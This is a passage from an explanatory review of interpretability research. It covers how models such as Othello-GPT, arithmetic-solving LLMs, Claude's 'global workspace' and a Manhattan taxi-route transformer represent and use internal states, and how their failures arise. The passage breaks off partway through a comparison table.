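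The clearest example of a state that a model represents but hardly uses comes from *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026). The model reads a random walk through a hidden grid in which each position is named after a fruit, and must say which fruit lies two steps to the right of another. The paper found that open-weight models encoded such structures but struggled to use them. Even the best closed models it tested were unreliable on the task.

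Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, put solved examples from other grids before the question. The models did better, although probes recovered the hidden grid equally well with and without the examples. The researchers then erased the model's internal map of the grid from the activations and measured how much more this hurt performance than erasing random directions. The difference was larger when the prompt contained examples, so the model was using its map more. The map had also moved to different directions in the activations, and probes trained on prompts with examples failed on prompts without them. For forecasting behaviour, this means that a change of prompt can alter both how much the model uses its map and which directions a probe must read to find it.

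### Unnatural activations

One objection to all these experiments is that an edit may produce activations that no real input would, so the network's behaviour there might be poor evidence of how it normally works. Baldwin reports such a case in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, where a strong enough push along a direction for a player's style made the network give all moves similar probabilities. A gentler edit to the corner square A1 also changed the probe's reading of the neighbouring disc on B2. The network then treated a move as unlikely that was legal on the intended board but not on the board the probe now read.

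Part of the reply is that simple edits also work. Nanda distrusted the original method because adjusting activations step by step can take a network far from its normal operation, but adding a single direction gave the same result. Random directions of the same size as the real edit are a useful control, because a general disturbance would show up in both. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which edits the language a model answers in, uses this control. A network that had stopped working properly would also be unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves of a board it had never seen. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) argues more generally that activation patching can only work if the activations are organised so that a replacement changes the behaviour instead of destroying it. Baldwin replaced all of Othello-GPT's activations for the latest move at a middle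 layer with values calculated from another game's board, and the output still largely fitted the new board.

These replies address the idea that successful edits are a kind of noise. They don't rule out that an edit affects the output along a route that ordinary inputs rarely use. Erasing a state, as Matsutani and colleagues did, tests this possibility better because it shows what the model loses without that state.

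### Outputs that fit more than one state

An output can also match the edited state without showing that the network represents all of it, because many boards allow the same moves. In Baldwin's example, changing the disc on A1 should not have changed the legal moves. Even without the edit, the predictions in Othello were already right for all but one or two moves on the new board, so the 0.12 errors after the edit are impressive only compared with the 2.68 before it.

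Li and colleagues also edited each square in turn and measured how much this changed the probability of the network's preferred move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In a version trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about strategy. That network's moves would be harder to predict from the rules alone.

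The objection is more serious for chess. After Karvonen's edit, 92 per cent of the larger network's moves were legal on the new board, but 85.4 per cent were legal on the original board. At least 77 per cent must have been legal on both, so we can't tell from those moves which board the network was using. Much of the improvement could have come simply from the edit making the network less likely to move one piece. But that would not explain the moves that were legal only on the new board, for instance because another piece moved to the square that the edit had emptied. These must have been at least 6.6 per cent of the total.

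## General procedures and bags of heuristics

The editing experiments show that Othello-GPT uses its internal board, but not how it works out the board from a list of moves. It might follow a general procedure, such as going through the game move by move and turning over every trapped disc. It might instead combine many heuristics, simple local rules that each give the right output for a limited range of inputs. Researchers say a network uses a bag of heuristics if it adds up the contributions of many heuristics and has no single general procedure. Both kinds of network can be right on almost every familiar input but may fail on different inputs off-distribution.

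### Subtraction by many small rules

A set of rules can find the answer to 226 − 68 even if none of them subtracts. Suppose one rule applies when the difference between two numbers is between 150 and 180, and raises the score of every answer in that range. Another rule does the same for 140 to 165. A third depends only on the last digits, 6 and 8, and raises the score of every answer that ends in 8. Only 158 gets all three increases, so the network answers 158.

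*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports rules like these in four language models released between 2021 and 2024. These models represent each number up to some limit (1,000 in Llama3-8B) as a single token, so they produce the whole answer in one step, whereas Mistral and Gemma write a sum one digit at a time.

To find the parts of the model that do the work, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38, and saved its activations. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activations of one component with the saved ones. If the component matters, 38 should become more likely and 158 less likely. They measured the effect as

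E = ½ [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ],

where P is a token's probability before the replacement and P\* its probability afterwards. Averaged over many prompts, this picked out a circuit, a small set of connected components that performs the task. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position. There, in the middle and late layers, the MLPs (the parts of a layer that process each position separately) produce the answer.

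The researchers then measured how much of the model's performance the circuit explains by replacing the activations of everything outside it with averages. They divided the correct answer's score by the highest score of any token, and rescaled the result so that the intact model gets 1 and a model with every component averaged gets 0. The circuit got 0.96. The correct answer can have a high score and still come second, so this does not mean the circuit was 96 per cent accurate. The test used only sums that the model had answered correctly, so it is stronger evidence about the model's successes than about its mistakes.

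Each MLP contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a number from its input, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the activations. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for correct answers. One neuron in layer 24 responds strongly to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of those results. Others respond to a property of a single operand, such as being even, and pass that information to later layers.

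A program compared the inputs that most activated each important neuron with the inputs that various heuristics should cover. It matched 91 per cent of the top 3,200 neurons for each operator to at least one heuristic. But the researchers had chosen the types of heuristic by eye. An overlap of 0.6 also counted as a match, so a neuron may follow its heuristic only loosely.

Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic reduced accuracy on the sums it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and reduced accuracy on other sums by less. The model could still answer many of the affected sums because other heuristics also raised the right answer's score. Switching off neurons from all the heuristics that applied to a particular sum reduced accuracy much further.

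The researchers compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers and found that, on average, more heuristic neurons applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right. But together those neurons raised the correct answer's score slightly less. To forecast an error, an observer therefore needs to know which heuristics apply to a sum, how strongly each responds to it, and how much each adds to each answer's score.

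Across published copies of Pythia-6.9B from different points in training, the heuristics built up gradually. They already explained most of the model's arithmetic in the earliest copy that was good at it, so they were not a temporary stage that a better method later replaced. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models with a separate token for each digit may do arithmetic differently.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

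If a model uses the same neurons for an arithmetic problem in any format, an observer who has studied those neurons on symbolic problems might be able to forecast the model's answers to word problems. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested this on three Llama-3 models. The models' accuracy depended heavily on the format. The table shows the percentage of 2,520 multiplications that each model got right.

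| Model | Symbols | Python code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0 | 73.3 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0 | 90.3 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4 | 96.9 | 65.3 |

The researchers identified the most important neurons for each of the three formats and kept those that appeared in all three sets. Switching off these shared neurons quickly ruined the models' arithmetic, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. They then took problems that a model answered correctly in one format and incorrectly in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 per cent of the failed multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

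Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. The copying experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears from the percentages. These neurons write the answer, so copying their activations from a successful run may just carry over a finished answer. The original fault could lie earlier, for instance in how the model picks the two numbers out of a story.

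The neurons' roles also varied between formats. Averaged over the four operators, only 30.6 per cent of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B fell into exactly the same families of heuristics in all three formats, although the families usually overlapped. Knowing what a neuron does with symbols therefore only partly helps predict what it does with words. The model also isn't fully coherent, since it can give different answers to two inputs that describe the same multiplication.

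### How Othello-GPT works out the board

Researchers who analysed Othello-GPT in 2024 proposed that it also relies on many local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives one of their rules: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule is sometimes wrong, because whether discs change colour depends on whose they are, but other rules can correct it. The 2024 researchers' best guess was that the network uses only a bag of independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out a single compact algorithm alongside the rules.

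Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically by training decision trees, which ask a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict each neuron's activity. Short trees gave good predictions for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. For each square, they then switched off the neurons that respond to one pattern, such as a particular diagonal, that makes a move there legal. They compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different pattern did.

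Outside the central 16 squares, the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of the cases that depended on the chosen pattern, and in 0.76 per cent of the others. So the rules helped predict which moves the damage would affect. But in most cases the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, so the network must have other ways of finding it.

In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) tested whether the network uses local rules to work out which discs to turn over. For each move, he kept only the neurons whose rules applied and replaced the activity of the others with averages. The network was no better at turning over the right discs than when he averaged all the neurons, except in later layers, where many neurons remained active. Maar calls this "mild evidence against" the bag of heuristics hypothesis, and notes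 that he tested only one kind of rule and may have had a bug in his code.

He also found signs of a mechanism that works across the whole board. The attention layers seem to copy each square's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that changed the colour. A simple version of this mechanism matched the colours the real attention layers wrote 82 per cent of the time, so it is at best a rough description.

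Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found a regular structure in the board representation. A standard probe learns 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three contents (mine, yours or empty). Their probe learns one list of numbers for each square and one for each kind of content, and combines them by multiplication. It reached 99 per cent accuracy with a little over half as many parameters, and edits based on it worked even when they changed several squares at once. This is evidence about how the network stores the board, but the network could still use many local rules to work out what is on each square.

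Othello-GPT's errors don't show whether it uses a general procedure or a bag of heuristics either. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1 per cent at move 58. Imperfect local rules could produce this pattern as their mistakes build up, but so could a general procedure that runs out of layers as the game gets longer.

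Local rules and general procedures also aren't sharply distinct. A computer chip adds numbers with logic gates, each of which performs a trivial operation on one or two bits. Together the gates form a general procedure, because a short description specifies all of them. Something similar may be true of legal moves in Othello. A legal move traps discs along a straight line, and the board has only about a thousand lines along which this can happen. A network with a neuron for each line would implement the full rule case by case. It would work even on boards that no game can reach, so Othello-GPT's success on such boards doesn't show that it avoids heuristics.

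Addition up to 1,000 involves about half a million pairs of numbers. Rules for ranges and last digits can cover all these pairs only by overlapping, and the result depends on the combined effect of the overlapping rules.

### Learning a general procedure, or half of one

Simpler tasks make it easier to see when a network has learned a general procedure. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that updates its current state after each symbol it reads. For example, an automaton that checks whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones needs two states and switches between them each time it reads a one. Following an automaton step by step takes one step per symbol, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

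*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that transformers can get around this limit. Each symbol stands for a change of state, and two changes in a row equal one combined change. A network can combine neighbouring changes in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for a thousand symbols. Many automata allow even shorter methods, such as counting all the ones at once and checking whether the total is even.

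These shortcuts are exact in theory, but the trained networks were less reliable. Networks trained on strings with about equally many zeros and ones did worse when the proportion changed. Counting would explain this, since a string of mostly ones gives a total that was rare in training. Someone who knows that the network counts, and which totals are common in the training data, can therefore predict which strings it is more likely to get wrong, even though it seems to have learned a correct general method.

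Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied a related task in which a model must give the order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. The models they trained consistently learned one of two methods. Some combined the rearrangements in groups, much as in the construction by Liu and colleagues. Others first used a shortcut to narrow down the possible orders, then combined the rearrangements to choose among those that remained. For example, three objects can stand in six orders, but an odd number of swaps can lead to only three of them. Models that didn't use the shortcut tended to generalise better, and the researchers could influence which method a model learned by first training it on a suitable task. The shortcut is a heuristic that is always true, so a correct heuristic is not enough to make a model reliable on new inputs.

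Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) show the clearest link between a circuit and its failures in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They kept training transformers long after the networks had learned their training data perfectly, until the networks suddenly began to answer new questions too, an effect called grokking. In the composition task, a network had to chain two facts, such as that Ada works for Brill and that Brill is based in Oslo, to conclude that Ada's employer is based in Oslo. In the comparison task, it had to compare two facts, such as Ada's age and Ben's.

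The researchers taught each network some facts only on their own, never as part of a combined question. After grokking, the networks for both tasks could answer new questions about facts that had appeared in other combined questions. Only the comparison network could also answer questions that used the facts taught on their own.

The layout of the circuits explains the difference. The composition network looks up Ada's employer in its lower layers and that employer's city in its upper layers, so it needs a copy of the second fact in the upper layers. Training rewarded storing that copy only if some combined question used the fact. The comparison network looks up both ages at once in its lower layers, where it stores all its facts. Wang and colleagues worked this out after seeing the failure, but the explanation also pointed to a remedy. Sharing weights across layers gives the upper layers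 access to the same facts, and it improved composition.

Both networks had learned a procedure that works for unfamiliar combinations. Someone who knew only this would have expected the composition network to handle the separately taught facts. To predict that it would fail, they would also have needed to know where the network stores its facts.

### Flexible and automatic processing in Claude

A large language model may compute some answers from a reusable internal state and others by fixed routes. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, report evidence for this division in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated a direction in the activations that, on average across a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later. In Claude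 Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

When the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" becomes active, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing that direction with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Similar replacements produced the expected answer in 70 per cent of 50 two-step questions. The researchers call this set of directions a workspace, because many later computations can use what it contains. For instance, replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent.

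This makes the workspace seem like the state from which the model computes its outputs in the argument for predictability, but such replacements gave the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials across 16 kinds of question, or 101 with a stronger edit. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the method may identify the wrong directions for them.

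The model also doesn't use the workspace for everything. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its workspace. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Someone who relied on the "French" in the workspace to predict both answers would have been right about the author and wrong about the continuation.

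A more drastic experiment removed the ten most active directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to produce. The strongest version of this edit reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, but hardly changed scores on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and extracting facts from a text. Performance on mathematical word problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning, presumably because it could read the intermediate results in its own text.

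These experiments support the premise that outputs depend on an internal state for some tasks and not for others. The workspace paper calls a task automatic if it doesn't depend on the workspace, so the model could perform an automatic task with heuristics or with a general procedure that doesn't use the workspace. The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

### When heuristics are predictable

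A network that relies on a heuristic can be predictable once an observer knows the rule, although people often assume that heuristics make behaviour erratic. A network that judges strings of brackets only by their first symbol is then as easy to predict as the skin classifier that relied on rulers. Similarly, in Singh and colleagues' experiment, knowing a rule helped them predict which moves would suffer when they removed that rule's neurons.

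A network's behaviour is harder to predict when an observer knows only some of its heuristics. Suppose a network chooses between answers A and B by adding up the contributions of all its heuristics. The known heuristics put A ahead by 10 points. Another 1,000 unknown heuristics each add 0.1 points to A's lead or subtract 0.1 from it, independently and with equal probability. Their total has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √1,000, or about 3.2 points, so A will almost certainly win. If the known heuristics put A ahead by only 1 point, an observer who predicts A will be right about 62 per cent of the time.

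The network in this example is deterministic, but it seems erratic because small changes to the input alter many small contributions that the observer can't see. The number of heuristics therefore matters less than how large a lead the known ones give the top answer. On familiar inputs, training has usually given the right answer a large lead. Off-distribution, the heuristics may conflict more often and leave a smaller lead. The sums that models got wrong in Nikankin and colleagues' study fit this account, because many heuristics applied to them but together supported the right answer less than they did for correct sums. The difference was small, though, and the unknown heuristics in a real model are unlikely to be independent.

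A network with a general procedure tends to fail in fewer ways, but each failure can affect a whole class of inputs. The composition network failed on the separately taught facts as a group, and the sorting networks that used the wrong procedure failed on almost all longer sequences. Such failures are easy to describe once found, but random testing can miss them. If a procedure fails on one input in 10,000, always of the same kind, a thousand random tests have about a 90 per cent chance of missing the failure. The network might then fail every time in a setting where inputs of that kind are common. If a bag of heuristics gets one input in a hundred wrong, with the errors scattered, the same number of tests will find about ten errors. That is enough for a fair estimate of the error rate on similar inputs, but not to predict which input will fail next.

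## The Manhattan taxi model: a good map and bad routes

A network's failures can be misleading about what it has learned. The best-studied example is a transformer trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. In 2024, researchers tested its routes and concluded that it was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". In September 2026, another group examined the same network's activations and found a nearly complete street map. Both findings can be true because the network sometimes fails to track its position on the map.

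### Learning a city from turns

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned Manhattan into a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each running one way from one intersection to the next. Every street has one of eight compass labels. No two streets leaving an intersection share a label, so a starting point and a list of directions determine a route. The researchers made three sets of training routes:

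- **Shortest paths** between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides (120 million tokens).
- **Noisy shortest paths**, found after randomly lengthening the streets, as traffic might (1.7 billion tokens).
- **Random walks**, which start at a random intersection and follow random streets for up to 100 moves (4.7 billion tokens).

Each route became a sequence of tokens: the origin, the destination, directions such as "N NW E", and an end marker. The training data included no coordinates or map. The network trained on shortest paths had 89 million weights, and the other two had 1.5 billion each.

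By the usual tests, all three networks seemed to have learned Manhattan's street layout. On new pairs of origins and destinations, 96 to 99 per cent of their routes were valid. The shortest-path network found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time. Probes on the last layer recovered the current intersection in more than 90 per cent of cases.

### Why legal moves are weak evidence

Vafa and colleagues treat the city as a finite automaton. Its state is the current intersection together with the destination, which gives about 21 million states, and each legal move leads from one state to another. A network recovers the automaton if

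L_network(s) = L_world(q), for every state q and every sequence s that leads to q.

Here L_world(q) is the set of legal continuations from q, and L_network(s) is the set of continuations the network accepts after reading s. In practice, the network accepts a continuation if it gives every token in the sequence a probability above some threshold, such as 1 per cent.

The researchers prove that a network recovers the automaton exactly if it always accepts every legal next token and no others. Next-token accuracy is still a poor test of recovery, because a network can be almost perfect on single tokens and encode almost nothing about the state.

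The paper's example is a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal if the chosen column has room. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, ignoring all previous moves, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states, because columns are rarely full.

Longer continuations reveal that the program does not track the board. If column 1 has three free spaces on one board and four on another, the same next moves are legal on both, but dropping four consecutive discs into column 1 is legal only on the second. The Myhill-Nerode theorem guarantees that some continuation separates any two different states in this way, provided the automaton has no redundant states. Vafa and colleagues call the shortest such continuations the boundary between the two states, and base two tests on it.

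**Compression** tests whether the network treats routes to the same state alike. The researchers take two routes of equal length that lead to the same intersection, with the same final destination. They sample 30 continuations from the network after the first route. The pair fails if, after the second route, the network gives any token in any of those continuations a probability below 1 per cent. The score is the share of pairs that pass.

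**Distinction** tests whether the network treats routes to different states differently. The true boundary between two such routes consists of continuations that are valid after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these that the network correctly accepts after one route and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of continuations in the network's own boundary that also belong to the true boundary.

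Together, the two tests measure coherence as it appears in the network's outputs. They gave a much worse picture than the usual tests:

| Training routes | Top move legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | About 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | About 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
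| Random walks | About 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The scores depend on how probable a token must be to count as accepted. With a threshold of one in a million, the random-walk network's compression rises to 0.99, but its distinction recall falls to 0.11 because it accepts many illegal continuations. No tested threshold gave it high scores on every measure.

### The reconstructed map and the detours

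Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They sampled 6,400 pairs of intersections, had the network generate a route for each, and traced the routes on a plan of Manhattan. They drew the real street if a move followed one, and otherwise added a street, choosing the end point that made the longest stretch of the remaining route legal. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have needed flyovers.

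For comparison, the researchers drew a second map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate. This map was much closer to the real one, so they rejected the idea that the network had a good map and made a few errors. But the comparison rules out only isolated, random errors. A network that represents the streets correctly but the taxi's position incorrectly will also make illegal moves, and the method will draw each one as a street that doesn't exist.

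In the detour test, the researchers replaced some of the network's moves with other legal ones, always leaving a valid way to the destination. When 1 per cent of moves were replaced at random, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest paths fell from 99 to 69 per cent. At 10 per cent, it fell to 8 per cent. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when half of its moves were replaced, partly because random detours resemble its training data. Shortest-path training data contain no wrong turns, so a single detour takes a network trained on them off-distribution.

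Othello-GPT shows the same split. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and kept making legal moves after detours. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00, and random detours at 10 per cent of moves reduced its share of fully legal games to 5 per cent. A low compression score is less damning for that version, because earlier moves may reveal who is playing, so treating two routes to the same board differently could help it predict human moves.

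### The map inside the network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the large random-walk network. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections, which gave one direction per intersection. To read the taxi's position, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18 of 48, this method was right at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections, on rides not used to compute the averages.

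They then tested whether the network uses these directions, with an edit they call teleportation. Suppose the taxi is one block south of its destination, so it should go north. The researchers subtract the direction for its current intersection and add the one for the intersection one block west of the destination, where the taxi should go east. After the edit, the network's top-ranked move was correct for the new position in 93 per cent of 200 such scenes, compared with none without the edit and 8 per cent when they used directions for random intersections. Across all the scenes they could construct, the edit worked more than half the time for 94 per cent of intersections.

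A list of intersections is not yet a map, because a map also has to record where the streets lead. Beckmann and colleagues tested for this in three ways:

1. They passed each intersection's average activations through the network's final output step. For 99.4 per cent of intersections, this gave exactly the right set of legal moves.
2. They added an intersection's direction to the activations, gave the network a legal move, and looked for the intersection whose direction grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6 per cent of streets and among the top five for 93.3 per cent.
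3. They trained a probe for each compass direction to predict the next intersection. It was right 89.2 per cent of the time at intersections left out of its training.

The second test is less reliable than its results suggest. When the researchers tracked a smaller network during training, its score on this test fell for most of the run while the probes' accuracy rose. They suspect the test becomes artificial as the network comes to rely on a longer record of past positions.

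The network uses its record of past positions to track the taxi. On rides of about 30 moves, erasing all past positions from the activations cut the accuracy of the position reading from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. Erasing all but the last six cut it only to 91.7 per cent, and erasing the past moves instead had almost no effect. The network therefore updates a running position instead of recalculating it from the whole list of turns.

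The network chooses among the legal moves using a pair of directions in its activations that encode the bearing of the destination, which the researchers call a goal compass. When they removed it, at least 99.5 per cent of moves were still legal, but for destinations 18 to 32 moves away, the share of rides that arrived fell from 94 to 23 per cent. So someone who knew only the street map could tell which moves the taxi might make, but would also need the compass to predict where it goes.

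### How the network loses its place

The network represents 4,516 intersections as directions in an activation space with only 1,600 dimensions, and nearly all the variation among those directions lies in a 244-dimensional subspace. The directions must therefore overlap, which is called superposition. Activity along one direction also produces a signal along others, and this interference can make the wrong intersection look like the current one.

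Let w be the strength of the signal along the true intersection's direction. Let c be the overlap between that direction and a wrong intersection's, from 0 for none to 1 for identical. The wrong intersection then reads c × w from the overlap alone, plus whatever stray activity e points its way. It overtakes the true one when

c·w + e > w, or e > (1 − c)·w.

Beckmann and colleagues restored weak signals by raising them to 509, in the network's arbitrary units. At that strength, a wrong intersection with an overlap of 0.08 outscores the correct one only if stray activity reaches 468, which is very unlikely because the typical level along any one direction was between about 50 and 90. If the signal falls to 171, stray activity only has to reach 157, and with more than 4,500 wrong intersections, this may well happen for at least one of them.

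The signal was weaker when the destination was far away, when the intersection's direction overlapped with many others, and when the route so far was unusual. Stray activity grew with the number of moves taken. Both problems occurred together late in a ride and far from the destination, which the researchers define as at least 60 moves taken and at least 20 still needed. Training almost never covered this situation, because a random walk tends to stay near its starting point. The typical training ride had a destination nine moves away, compared with 32 for the pairs Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map.

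Beckmann and colleagues generated 20,000 rides between such distant pairs. The taxi reached its destination in 81 per cent of them and made an illegal move in 8.5 per cent. Positions deep in a ride and far from the goal made up 5.4 per cent of all positions but accounted for 57.4 per cent of the illegal moves, so an illegal move was about 24 times as likely there as elsewhere.

The reason the signal weakens is less clear. Changing only the destination token, from a nearby destination to a distant one, reduced the signal in 86.5 per cent of cases, even though the taxi was in the same place. The researchers suspect that the network learned this adjustment, but they don't know what purpose it serves.

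### Types of failure and their repair

The researchers sorted the 1,681 illegal moves by what the activations looked like just before each one. They then removed the stray activity from the part of the activations that encodes position and measured how much this reduced the probability of illegal moves.

| Failure | Share | What happens | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full corruption | 28.7% | The signal is so weak that an unrelated intersection is the most active | 63% |
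| Fatal slip | 24.7% | An intersection that partly resembles the true one is the most active | 80% |
| Silent slip | 23.9% | The true intersection is the most active, but others still add support for illegal moves | 90% |
| Give-up slip | 16.2% | A signal to stop the ride appears, along with unusually high stray activity | 74% |
| Unlucky draw | 6.0% | Illegal moves had a total probability below 0.1 per cent, but random sampling picked one | Not applicable |

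The remaining 0.5 per cent fitted no category. Random edits of the same size served as controls. The researchers also produced the failure by weakening the signal and adding noise at points where the network had located the taxi correctly. This is strong evidence that interference causes illegal moves.

In a final test, the researchers added the true intersection's direction after every move. The share of rides with no illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, eliminating about two thirds of the failures. This supports the diagnosis, but it is not a practical remedy, because it requires a separate program that knows the taxi's true position, and with such a program the network would hardly need to track the position itself.

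The network would fail more often if its directions overlapped at random. Beckmann and colleagues grouped the intersections by their legal moves, which gave 104 groups, and found that 91 per cent of directions were closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. They call this affordance packing. If the network confuses two intersections where the taxi can go only north or east, its next move will still be legal, and the record of past positions can then correct the mistake. On difficult rides, a wrong intersection was the most active at 1.5 per cent of steps, and about two thirds of these slips ended within five moves. The wrong intersection typically had the same legal moves as the true one in the mildest slips, but typically shared only a third of them in fatal slips.

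This arrangement also makes mistakes easy to miss if you check only whether moves are legal, much as a random player's ignorance is easy to miss on an almost empty Connect-4 board. Early in training, the smaller network learned what kind of crossing the taxi was at before it learned which one. After 3,000 steps, the researchers could read the complete set of legal moves for 98 per cent of intersections, but could reliably identify only 22 per cent of the intersections themselves.

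### The 2024 tests reconsidered

If the map is good, the low compression score needs another explanation. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, 94 of which failed. In every pair, the activations at the end of both routes gave the correct intersection. The failures arose later, when the continuations had taken the taxi deep into a ride and the goal was still far away.

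They checked this by keeping 60 pairs of routes fixed and moving only the destination. When the destination was one to four moves away, compression was 0.98. When it was more than 60 moves away, compression was 0.17, although the position reading at the end of the routes was still almost always correct. Illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand.

Part of this fall would occur in any imperfect network. A typical continuation had 17 moves for the nearest goals and 85 for the farthest, so 30 continuations contain about 500 moves for the nearest and 2,500 for the farthest, and one bad token fails the pair. A poor network can also score too well. Early in training, when fewer than 2 per cent of its rides stayed on real streets, the smaller network scored 0.40, since it can accept the same wrong continuations after both routes. Comparing activations instead of outputs can avoid both problems.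 *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) does this on a different task, by measuring the extent to which two inputs that lead to the same state activate the same neurons.

Compression is still informative about behaviour, because someone who relies on the network's routes cares about illegal moves whether they come from a bad map or from the network losing track of its position. But it is a mistake to treat the score as a measure of the map.

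Interference explains the detour results less fully. Vafa and colleagues found that 74 per cent of routes were valid when they forced random legal moves, and 51 per cent when they forced the network's least likely legal move. Beckmann and colleagues also forced the least likely move and found that 63 per cent of rides succeeded, so the results of the two papers aren't directly comparable. A single forced move did not noticeably weaken the position signal, but repeated ones did, because the least likely move nearly always leads away from the goal, leaving the taxi far from it late in the ride. Yet supplying the true position raised success only from 63 to 72 per cent, removing about a quarter of the failures. In about a tenth of detour rides, the taxi made no illegal move but stopped in the wrong place, which a better position signal would not necessarily prevent.

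### Training for a better map

A transformer trained only to predict the next token can look back at all earlier tokens, so it has no need to gather what it knows into one tidy state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a second task. A small extra network receives the transformer's final activations and the next token, and must predict the transformer's next activations:

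ĥ(t+1) = p( h(t), x(t+1) ).

Training adjusts both networks to reduce the error, after which the extra network is no longer needed. For a taxi, h(t) should encode the current position, x(t+1) is a turn, and h(t+1) should encode the next position, so the transformer can reduce the error by learning where streets lead. The researchers prove that if training succeeds perfectly on both tasks, h(t) contains everything from the past that helps predict the future. But h(t) may also contain irrelevant details of the route, so the proof doesn't guarantee that routes to the same place lead to the same state.

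On random walks, the method raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71 and the share of valid routes with 75 per cent random detours from 85 to 95 per cent. Training a network to predict several future tokens at once also gave 95 per cent on detours, but with a compression score of 0.64. A variant of that training method did slightly better on detours than ordinary training, at 87 per cent, with about half the compression score, at 0.32. These networks trained for six passes through the data instead of one, and the test used closer destinations, so the scores are not comparable with those from 2024.

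Training a network to predict several tokens ahead can also teach it streets that don't exist. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens in a tiny model trained on only two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. The model learns only the real connections when trained to predict one step ahead, but training it to predict two steps also strengthens a connection from A to D, which is in neither route. This happens because C and D both lead to E, so the training signal for predicting E from A strengthens A's connections to both.

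The proposed remedy pulls each long-range prediction towards the activations the network has when it actually follows the route. On the shortest-path taxi data, this raised compression from 0.108 to 0.143. It also raised the share of valid routes from 69 to 73 per cent when detours were introduced at 1 per cent of moves. These gains are small compared with the effect of changing the training routes.

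Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to five networks, including two that Teoh and colleagues had trained:

| Network | Intersections reliably read | Next intersection predicted | Difficult rides without an illegal move | Success with least likely detours |
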